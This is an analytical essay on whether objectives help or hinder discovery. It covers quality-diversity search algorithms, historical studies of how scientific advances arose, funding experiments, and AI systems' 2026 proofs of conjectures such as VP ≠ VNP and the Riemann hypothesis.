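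A small version of their example has 11 points on the left and 19 on the right, with a line from each left point to each right point, making 209 lines. The goal is to choose at most 11 points that touch as many lines as possible. The best choice is all 11 left points, which touch every line. Choosing 11 right points touches only 121. Replacing one of those with a left point lowers the total to 119, and improving on 121 requires replacing at least four points at once. If each of the 30 points has a 1 in 30 chance of being switched in or out, that happens about once in 13 million tries.

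MAP-Elites can avoid this trap by using one cell for each number of chosen points and keeping the best solution in each cell. A left point touches 19 lines and a right point touches 11, so the best one-point solution is a left point. Adding a second left point gives the best two-point solution, and so on up to 11 points, with only one change needed at each step.

Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score on every problem in a broad class that includes this one. The average number of tries this takes grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. On their example, the average number of tries the ordinary algorithm takes to get past slightly over half of the best score grows exponentially. They proved a similar gap for a second problem, which is to cover every item in a collection at the lowest cost.

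The exponential average in the example comes from a very rare start, in which one initial candidate chooses exactly the wrong points and all the others exceed the limit. Copies of the bad candidate must then fill the population. Almost no runs begin this way, but the wait that follows is so long that it dominates the average. In large versions, a typical run would struggle because random candidates choose about half the points, while the limit is about a third. Every candidate over the limit scores −1, however far over it is, so the search can't use the score to get below the limit. A penalty for each extra point would remove that obstacle.

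The proof that MAP-Elites succeeds follows the steps of the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever point touches the most new lines. The greedy algorithm follows the objective at every step and has the same 63% guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that MAP-Elites can beat one kind of objective-based search, but the greedy algorithm, which is also objective-based, does just as well on the same problem.

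### Making problems and solutions together

In all these methods, people supply the problem, which limits what the search can find. Brant and Stanley partly removed this limit with minimal criterion coevolution, which evolves mazes and robots together. A minimal criterion is a pass mark with no reward for exceeding it. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. According to Wang and colleagues, the mazes became more complex and the robots continued to solve them, without a behaviour function or an archive.

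But the program doesn't reward a robot for improving once it passes. It also discards any maze that no current robot can solve, even if a little training would be enough. The mazes can therefore become harder only by chance, and only to a level that some robot can already handle.

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, adds training. It works with a simulated two-legged walker and terrains that range from flat ground to courses with gaps, stumps and rough surfaces. Each terrain has its own neural network, which POET trains to walk there. POET also alters existing terrains to make new ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current networks. From time to time, it tests networks on one another's terrains. If a network does better on a terrain than the terrain's own network, POET uses it there instead. For example, a network trained to step over stumps might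 walk better on rough ground than the network trained there.

Wang and colleagues took difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks on them from scratch with the same training method. This failed on many of the terrains. Training on a series of gradually harder terrains that led up to the difficult one also failed. Moving networks between terrains was essential to POET's success.

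The failure of the graded series is the more telling result, because engineers often use such a series when direct training fails. However, the test used terrains on which POET had already succeeded, much as Woolley and Stanley used pictures that Picbreeder had already produced. A fairer test would also include terrains chosen beforehand, which POET might never reach because it cannot aim at a particular terrain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that direct training could not reproduce what POET found, but it provides much less evidence about how often POET would find what a person needs.

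POET trains every network towards an objective, although it has no final terrain as its goal. Its terrains are also limited to the kinds of obstacle its designers allowed for. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Returning to earlier places in a game

Go-Explore uses an archive to play video games in which rewards are rare or misleading. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must explore rooms full of traps and may go a long time without scoring. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached and how to get back to them. It chooses one, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. If it finds a better way to reach a stored situation, such as one with a higher score, it replaces the old route. After finding a good solution, it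 trains a neural network to imitate it and cope with random variations.

Clune calls this exploration phase "an enhanced version of MAP-Elites". According to his slides, Go-Explore averaged 660,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, and its best score was about 18 million, compared with a human record of 1,219,200. It averaged 59,000 on Pitfall, another Atari game. Earlier programs had scored above zero on Pitfall only with human demonstrations or when tested on a version of the game without randomness.

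To reach these scores, Go-Explore relied on the game having no randomness during exploration, so it could return exactly to stored situations. It also relied on the programmers' knowledge of the game to decide which situations counted as different, for example by tracking rooms and keys. Without that knowledge, its average score on Montezuma's Revenge was about 43,000. A version published in 2021 could also train a network to return to stored situations, so it could explore games with random events.

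Go-Explore keeps the game's score as a single overall objective. But a situation with a low score can stay in the archive because the program compares it only with other ways of reaching the same situation. The program can therefore explore from places that a search for high scores would have abandoned.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A program that generates its own tasks can produce endless dull ones. For example, widening a gap by one centimetre creates a new terrain that a walker can learn, but it adds almost nothing. OMNI, a method that Clune, Lehman and Stanley helped to develop in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting, given what the agent can already do. It combines this judgment with a measure of whether the agent is making progress on each task. The idea is that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model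 trained on their writing should have learned something about the difference. OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, also uses language models to write the code for new tasks.

The judge is then itself an objective, and a search can exploit its mistakes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) demonstrates the problem with image classifiers. The researchers used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for 1,000 classes at once, with the classifier's confidence as the score. The search produced pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence but people could not recognise. Evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same results.

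Having 1,000 goals didn't protect the search from the classifier's errors, because the same classifier judged every goal. Goal switching may help a search escape a local optimum, but it can't correct an error that every score shares. The people who used Picbreeder had different tastes, so one person's odd preference affected only part of the collection.

OMNI's judge has an advantage over a fixed classifier because it takes account of what the agent has already learned, so a task that was once interesting need not remain so. But a lasting blind spot in the judge could still affect every choice. The AI agents that Earle and colleagues used to breed pictures kept returning to the same favourites, which suggests that a language model's sense of what is interesting can be narrow even when its inputs aren't designed to fool it. The danger grows when a task generator tries many variations and keeps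 only those that the judge approves.

### Whether a single overall goal does harm

These methods can be interpreted in two ways. Objectives may work well when there are many of them and candidates can move between them. Alternatively, the number of objectives may be incidental, and the methods may succeed because no single goal governs the whole search.

The experiments mostly favour the idea that switching matters. MAP-Elites found a better network than the ordinary algorithm on the eight-pixel task, which used one performance measure across the whole grid. Gaier and colleagues found that quality diversity did much better than objective-based search with a single target picture. Both searches succeeded with an overall goal. They differed from ordinary search in that a promising but weak candidate did not have to compete with the current leader. Separate searches for each class did worse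 than a joint search with the same goals.

Recent methods that combine novelty with an objective also keep an overall goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, give a standard formula:

score = w × performance + (1 − w) × novelty

Performance has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and novelty has weight 1 − *w*. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 for performance and 0.1 for novelty, and candidate B scores 0.4 and 0.8. With *w* = 0.8, A's combined score is 0.74 and B's is 0.48. With *w* = 0.5, A's is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, so B ranks higher. Liu and colleagues argue that dropping performance is too restrictive in practice, because two candidates can behave similarly under the chosen description but perform very differently. Their method runs several related searches together, steers them towards different regions, and shares useful finds between them.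 It helped most on problems with deceptive objectives.

Specialists disagree about whether quality-diversity search is a form of optimisation. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) treats it as a branch of optimisation in which the objective function returns a description of behaviour along with a score. Pugh and colleagues consider it a departure from optimisation, because every region of the behaviour space matters equally and diversity takes priority over quality. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since someone who wants only the best robot can run MAP-Elites and ignore the other solutions in the grid.

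This work supports Stanley and Lehman's advice to collect stepping stones. It counts against their bolder suggestion, to have no objective at all, because most of these methods improved on novelty search by restoring a measure of quality. The case for doing without an overall goal is stronger when nobody can name the goals in advance, as with POET, whose terrains did not exist until the program made them. Cully and colleagues, by contrast, could list the features of a gait before the search began.

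POET's experiment can't show whether an overall goal would have hurt, because the graded series both followed a single path and had a target, while POET did neither. To separate the two effects, researchers could test a version of POET that still kept many terrains and moved networks between them, but favoured new terrains that resembled a chosen target. If this version reached the target about as often as POET reaches terrains of similar difficulty, the problem with the graded series was its single path. If it failed as the graded series did, the problem was having a target.

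## Studies of how scientific discoveries came about

Stanley and Lehman rely on historical examples for science and invention, because researchers can't rerun history with a target to see what changes, as they can with POET. Their examples include the vacuum tubes in early computers, the engine in the Wright brothers' aircraft, and the microwave oven. In 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a tube built to drive radar sets rather than to heat food, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

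The parts of an invention can come from places where its inventor would not have looked. The blogger kingcnut, in *Review Essay* (2026), notes that vacuum tubes were first used to detect radio signals. Someone planning a computer in 1900 would have had little reason to work on radio detection, yet ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, used more than 18,000 vacuum tubes.

But the people who developed vacuum tubes, engines and magnetrons had their own goals, such as better radio and radar. The history looks more like goal switching in quality-diversity search than like search without any purpose.

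The examples also all start from a success, so they leave out the failures that a fair comparison needs. Suppose that 1,000 unaimed projects lead to 10 great discoveries and 100 aimed projects lead to 5. Two-thirds of the great discoveries then come from unaimed work, even though an aimed project was five times as likely to lead to one.

### Weapons and the choice of a starting date

The US Department of Defense made an early attempt to study the origins of technical advances by counting cases instead of relying on anecdotes. In the 1960s, teams of its scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapon systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for advances missing from older equipment of the same kind, and traced each one back to the people who had the idea and first tested it. The final report, *Project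 HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 of these advances.

Mission-directed work produced far more of the 710 events than basic science, which produced only a handful. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

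The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, commissioned a study that reached the opposite result. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them). About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, meaning research not driven by a particular application.

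The history of ferrites, compounds that early computers used for memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. It continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the first commercial use of ferrites in computers in the early 1950s. As with the vacuum tube, work in other fields led to a computer component, but this history lists every step.

The two studies disagree partly because they looked back over different periods. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, and they finished collecting data in 1967. According to the Hindsight report, basic research on an assigned problem usually took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some basic research that aimed only to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. The study covered only about 20 years, so it could hardly have counted research that took that long to be used. The TRACES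 histories go back as far as the 1850s, and the two kinds of research in them differ in timing.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already complete | Mission-oriented events already complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the starting date matters. Of every 100 events in the TRACES histories, 70 were non-mission. Counting only events from the 20 years before the innovation would leave 21 of those 70, and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

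The window explains a good part of the gap between 70% and a handful, but not all of it. The rest must come from what each study traced and how it sorted the results. The Hindsight teams counted an advance only if the older equipment lacked it, which leaves out all the science that old and new missiles share. They also classed basic research as directed if it was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by a mission-oriented agency, so the work of a physicist who followed her own curiosity inside such a programme could count as directed. The choice of cases in TRACES had the opposite effect, since the electron microscope and matrix isolation are tools for scientists and naturally have a lot of science behind them.

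Counting events also gives each one equal weight. The transistor was one of the few Hindsight events from basic science, but it counts the same as an improved component in a single torpedo. A study that weighted events by importance might reach a different total, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

Hindsight's most useful findings are about research that was neither clearly directed nor clearly undirected. Four groups of scientific advances mattered to an unusually large number of the weapon systems: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail which problems were holding design engineers back.

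The Hindsight teams also looked at important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. Fairly often, a researcher's peers knew about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit, so the researcher broke away and found money elsewhere. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of funding. Although this was a defence ministry's study and favours mission-directed work, it reaches the same conclusion as Stanley and Lehman, who also want researchers to be able to pursue ideas that their colleagues reject.

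The report also recognizes the value of basic science, arguing that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids.

### Heart surgery and the meaning of "basic"

Medical researchers worried that governments would apply the lessons of weapons research to their field. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets". In reply, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study in 1976 of the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes how the study worked.

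Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to name important advances and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on them. With the help of consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that doctors had needed for the winning advances. Open-heart surgery required, among other things, blood typing, anticoagulants, the electrocardiogram, methods of cooling the body and a pump that could add oxygen to blood. They then examined about 4,000 papers and picked 529 as essential.

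Comroe and Dripps reported that 62% of the essential papers were basic research and that 41% were not clinically oriented when they were written. The two percentages measure different things. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever its purpose. They called a paper clinically oriented if it mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease, not counting any speculation at the end.

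By those definitions, 62% of the essential papers were basic research and 59% had a clinical aim, so at least 21% were both. Supporters of basic research and supporters of targeted research can therefore cite the same set of papers. For the argument about goals, whether a paper had a clinical aim matters more than whether it was basic, and most of the essential work had at least a broad medical purpose. However, a sentence about disease in a paper's introduction is weak evidence of its authors' aims.

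Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their experts or how they narrowed thousands of papers to a few hundred. The tracing also had no obvious place to stop. For example, doctors had known for some time about giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth, to help the baby's lungs mature, but the practice spread only after a statistical analysis combined the existing trials. The statistical method was therefore essential too, and a strict tracing would have to include its history. Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

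They then tried a more mechanical method. They took recent papers on five advances in newborn care, collected everything those papers cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. This took them back about 17 years, and between 2% and 21% of the research they found was basic. They rightly caution against reading too much into the result. Clinical papers may mostly cite other clinical papers, so a method that keeps only the most-cited ones can miss the laboratory work behind them. The 17-year window is also shorter than Hindsight's.

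None of these figures can show whether aimed research works better than unaimed research. Better studies could fix the definitions, but any study that works backwards from successful advances will miss the projects that failed.

### Funding studies that include the failures

A better method is to start with scientists or grants and follow them forward in time. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically funds a specific project with defined results, often for three years, and does not readily forgive failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change research direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their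 appointment still get two years of funding.

The study compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who worked in similar fields and had won prestigious early-career prizes. When HHMI appointed them, the HHMI scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore dropped scientists without a good match, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group, and, for most of their measures, compared how much each group's output changed.

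| Papers after appointment | Estimated effect of HHMI funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The rise in flops suggests that the scientists took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, we would expect more hits but not more flops. HHMI scientists also worked on newer topics, and the keywords on their later papers overlapped less with those on their earlier ones. But the evidence on flops is less solid than the evidence on hits, because before the statistical adjustments the two groups had almost the same average number of flops, about 3.5 and 3.4 per scientist.

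The two groups' output was similar for about three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. An evaluation at the end of a normal three-year grant would therefore have shown no benefit from the scheme.

HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The blogger Nintil finds the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts it would hold if the program expanded beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt it would hold after such an expansion, because the reviews depend on detailed advice from a few eminent scientists. They also can't rule out that HHMI's judges are good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway.

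If the effect is real, it shows that scientists do better when funders give them time and let them change course, but it is little evidence about whether they should have goals. HHMI asks for a short research plan, and at the second review it is much more likely to renew people who have produced highly cited work. A funder that lets scientists choose their direction for ten years and then judges the results does not use an objective to guide the research, but it still tests for success.

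The study opens with an example of the same distinction. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into that project. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Capecchi reached an ambitious goal by aiming directly at it, and would have been misled by the reviewers' estimate of which project looked most promising.

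Research results can also differ from what scientists planned. In the late 1970s, a study for NSF's governing board identified some 85 significant advances of the previous 20 years in mathematics, chemistry, astronomy and the earth sciences. Only about half had resulted directly from explicit research proposals. The other half may include work that scientists had planned but funded in other ways, so the study doesn't show how often discoveries are unexpected.

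Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, followed 365,380 NIH grants, nearly every one from 1980 to 2007. About 31% led to papers that private companies later cited in patents. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent by the funded researchers or their institutions, so most of the practical effect came through people other than those who did the research.

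Li and colleagues then split the grants by purpose. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the grants whose summaries mentioned a disease and from 30% of the others. They cited research on patients and other research equally often. They also made no distinction in how often they cited grants that answered an official call for work on a particular topic and grants for which scientists had chosen the topic themselves, though patents on approved drugs cited the first group slightly more often. Research that did not target a disease seemed to take longer to contribute to drugs but to go on contributing for longer.

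These results count somewhat against both sides. The official calls should have done clearly worse than scientists' own choices if goals imposed from above did serious harm, and research that named no disease should have fallen much further behind if targeting were the key to useful results. The measure is crude, though, because a patent may cite a paper for legal reasons, and the method misses research that reached a patent only through a second paper. It also records whether a grant led to anything patentable, which is a much lower bar than a great discovery. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest aims, so a tie at this level does not contradict them.

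### More output from each scientist, fewer topics overall

Measures of individual success can also miss changes across a field. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller and led to less follow-up work in which scientists engaged with one another. The researchers suggest that AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data.

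Scientists who adopt AI probably differ from the rest in ambition and resources, so AI may not have caused all of the individual gains. A 5% narrowing also doesn't prove that science is losing important discoveries, but it is the kind of harm that Stanley and Lehman's argument predicts. Each scientist can make a sensible choice by the usual measures while the collection of stepping stones becomes less varied, a loss that won't appear in any individual's record.

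### Kinds of lucky accident

Supporters of undirected research often cite accidental discoveries, but these differ in what they imply about the role of goals. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) drew on the sociologist Robert Merton's archives to sort examples into four types, each named after a person.

| Type | What the researcher was doing | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Looking for one thing | Something else |
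| Mertonian | Looking for one thing | That same thing, by an unexpected route |
| Bushian | Exploring without a target | The answer to a known problem |
| Stephanian | Exploring without a target | Something that found a use later |

Spencer's discovery from the chocolate bar is Walpolian, because he was working on radar. So is that of the sweetener aspartame, which a chemist discovered by licking a finger while working on something unrelated. Charles Goodyear's discovery of how to make rubber durable is Mertonian, because he had spent years trying to do that when, as the story goes, some rubber mixed with sulphur touched a hot stove. The crystal chemistry of 1895 that later contributed to computer memory looks Stephanian.

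Only the Bushian and Stephanian types involve search without a target. Walpolian accidents support the idea that great finds often come to people who were not looking for them, but those people were looking for something else, and that search led to the find. Mertonian accidents, such as Goodyear's, count against the strongest version of Stanley and Lehman's claim. Goodyear found what he was looking for, and many people without his goal would have thrown the scorched rubber away.

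Accidents also tend to be only the start of a discovery. As kingcnut points out, other people had noticed that magnetrons heat things before Spencer did, but he was the first to investigate. Alexander Fleming found penicillin by chance but could not purify it into a usable drug. A team under Howard Florey deliberately did much of that work. Penicillin research gained its aim partway through, so it can't be classified as simply aimed or unaimed.

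### Apollo, the Manhattan Project and a fair test

The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in 1945, and Apollo put people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Both were ambitious projects with a target from the start. Kingcnut raises the Moon landings as an objection to Stanley and Lehman's book and answers that many of the steps were already engineering problems. They were not yet engineering problems in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. Stanley and Lehman's argument allows for this answer because they accept objectives that are "only a stepping stone away".

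The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the view that ambitious projects depend on discoveries made while looking for something else. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in 1938, in experiments that they expected to produce other heavy elements. This was a Walpolian accident, in which a search for one thing turns up another. A government that had set out to build an atomic bomb in 1900 would not have known to fund those experiments.

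But both projects also had to make stepping stones of their own. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists learned that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium from reactors, so they had to develop a much harder one that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium.

The Hindsight teams found something similar in ordinary weapons. Development of at least three systems began after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed, but the dates of the advances show that they did not. For one of the three, the LANCE missile, about 41% of the advances came after development had started. For Minuteman II, another missile, the figure was about 60%. The Hindsight report attributes the mistaken assurances to engineers who extrapolated too confidently from past experience. These cases show that people at the time can't reliably tell whether the advances a project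 needs have already been made. They also show that a project with a fixed goal can produce a large share of the missing advances itself, though these were mostly advances in technology and not new science.

The larger problem with this answer is that it lets no result count against the claim. A defender can say that the stepping stones must have been in place whenever a project succeeds, and that the goal must have been too ambitious whenever one fails. But Apollo and the Manhattan Project do not refute the claim, because critics pick them from among the successes, just as Stanley and Lehman pick vacuum tubes. The "war on cancer" that the US government began in 1971 also had money and a clear aim, but it did not bring the general cure its supporters hoped for.

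The claim can be tested if someone judges how distant a goal is before anyone knows the outcome. Experts could list what is missing for each of many goals and estimate how hard each missing piece will be to find. Funders could then support some fields with projects aimed at those goals and others with long, loose grants, and count all the results, including the failures. If Stanley and Lehman are right, aimed projects will do well on near goals but lose their advantage as the number of missing pieces grows. If aimed projects consistently reached distant goals at least as often as projects on loose grants did, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

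Nobody has run such a test, and it would take decades. A quicker one is possible in mathematics. Mathematicians state famous conjectures precisely and argue about what is missing long before anyone knows how to prove them, and AI systems have now begun to prove some of these conjectures.

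## AI systems that made discoveries towards stated targets

In 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that mathematicians had stated decades earlier and had tried to prove ever since. These proofs refute the strong claim, as worded, that great discoveries come only when nobody is seeking them. They are harder to weigh against the milder claims, because a mathematician can aim at a theorem without any measure of how close a proof is.

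Stanley and Lehman accept aiming at goals that are one stepping stone away, so it matters how distant the AI systems' targets looked beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on one site put a proof in the 2040s as of July 2026, and around 2035 shortly before the announcement. The proof came in November. A defender of Stanley and Lehman can still argue that the last step must have been short, but only by inferring this from the success.

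### Permanents and determinants

The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a larger square matrix, both combine all the products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

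Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that additions and multiplications alone allow no such shortcut for the permanent. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes it as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

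Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound on the number of operations. Leaving out a constant factor in the exponent, the bound is

2^((log₂ n)^(4/3)) = n^((log₂ n)^(1/3))

The exponent of n in the bound is 2 when n is 256, and 3 when n is about 134 million. It grows very slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, so there is still a huge gap between it and the bound for later work to close.

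Ketan Mulmuley had built a whole research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, around the question of permanents and determinants. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has followed these results closely, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that neither proof uses it. He thinks both proofs shorten a supposed fast computation and then apply diagonalisation, which means building an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in 1891 to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. This bears on the argument about stepping stones, because the proofs reached the target with a much older tool than the ones developed by people who had aimed at it for decades.

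### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2008 or 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

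Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if a polynomial's value varies much, some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the value and d is the polynomial's degree. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits.

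Aaronson and Ambainis wanted this because of its consequences for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, fill in its value, and repeat. In the example, it would read x₄ first, which would narrow the polynomial's value from between 0.1 and 0.9 to a range 0.3 wide. Once no remaining bit has much influence, the conjecture implies that the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes. The conjecture therefore implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than ordinary computers.

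The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof by running its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day, and Lean verified it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. These improvements slightly support letting a search wander, although the system already had the proof by then.

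In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model itself, so it is unclear whether anything in the run scored or rewarded partial progress. People had aimed at the conjecture before, and some specialists organised their entire research around it. *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, also by Aaronson, records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 and retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves with some more years, which would make it a nearer goal than the Riemann hypothesis.

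### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the number of primes up to n differs by little more than the square root of n from the number expected if each whole number x above 2 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of a function called zeta, whose relevant zeros all lie within 1/2 of a certain line. Bernhard Riemann thought it very likely that they lie exactly on that line.

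On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17.4 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Rubinstein ran four checks of the code, including one with a second, independently written checker, and all finished without errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

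More is known about this search than about most of the others, because a person took part in it. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just published and ends on 16 November. Alpöge had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified "toy setting". He steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem, and Claude then went further than he could follow in detail. He and Claude adapted mathematics that includes an argument by Stepanov about a related but easier version of the hypothesis, which mathematicians had proved long ago.

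Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. By contrast, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the more than 370 results it published on 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. After the prompt, the agent in those cases worked without a curriculum of graded tasks or stepping stones chosen by people. The model had learned any stepping stones it needed in training or found them itself.

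### Did the goal guide the search?

Defenders of Stanley and Lehman can reply that a conjecture is only a test for when to stop searching. Lean accepts a finished proof and rejects an unfinished one, but it does not measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion. A prover can also use Lean to check whether a single lemma, an intermediate theorem, is true. This check resembles a minimal criterion because a lemma either passes or fails, but it does not show whether the lemma will help prove the target theorem.

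This reply is right about Lean but leaves out the role of the conjecture. A mathematician who knows the target can work backwards and ask what would be enough to prove it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the finished argument as one hard estimate about sums over primes, followed by two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. Once someone knows those two steps, the problem narrows to proving the estimate. A finished proof does not show the order in which its parts were found, but Alpöge's account leaves little doubt that he chose situations because they seemed promising for this particular theorem.

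A goal can guide a search through reasoning as well as through a score. The algorithm in Stanley and Lehman's maze experiments had no statement of the problem from which to derive a useful subgoal, so it could only rank the results of random changes. A model with a conjecture in its prompt can use it to choose every step. It was never obvious that results from searches that rank random changes would carry over to searches that reason from the goal.

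Their point about scores holds up better, and the Riemann proof provides an example. A natural measure of progress was the greatest distance from the critical line at which a zero could still lie. Before November, an AI proof had already lowered it from 1/2 to 3/8. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this result has most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the 3/8 proof.

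But a different result set Alpöge thinking. He praises OpenAI for publishing an argument whose conclusion another method had already strictly improved on, because he recognised in it a simple form of Stepanov's idea. Both sides can use this example. Someone who kept only the best result so far would have discarded the argument, but Alpöge could see how its method might be developed because he was looking for this very proof.

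### Where the tools and the questions came from

Another reply is that the AI systems only assembled tools that people had made for other purposes. The Riemann proof fits this description well, because it uses a large share of modern number theory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the proof draws on most of the last 50 years of the subject. Nobody could have commissioned all that work as preparation for this theorem in 1859, when Riemann posed the hypothesis.

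The Aaronson-Ambainis proof drew only partly on earlier work aimed at the same target. PSI names ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, and from David Reimer, among the proof's foundations. Lovett and Zhang had been working towards the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture itself. Reimer had a different stated target, a conjecture in probability theory unrelated to quantum computing, which he proved. Like the vacuum tube, his work later helped with a goal it wasn't developed for.

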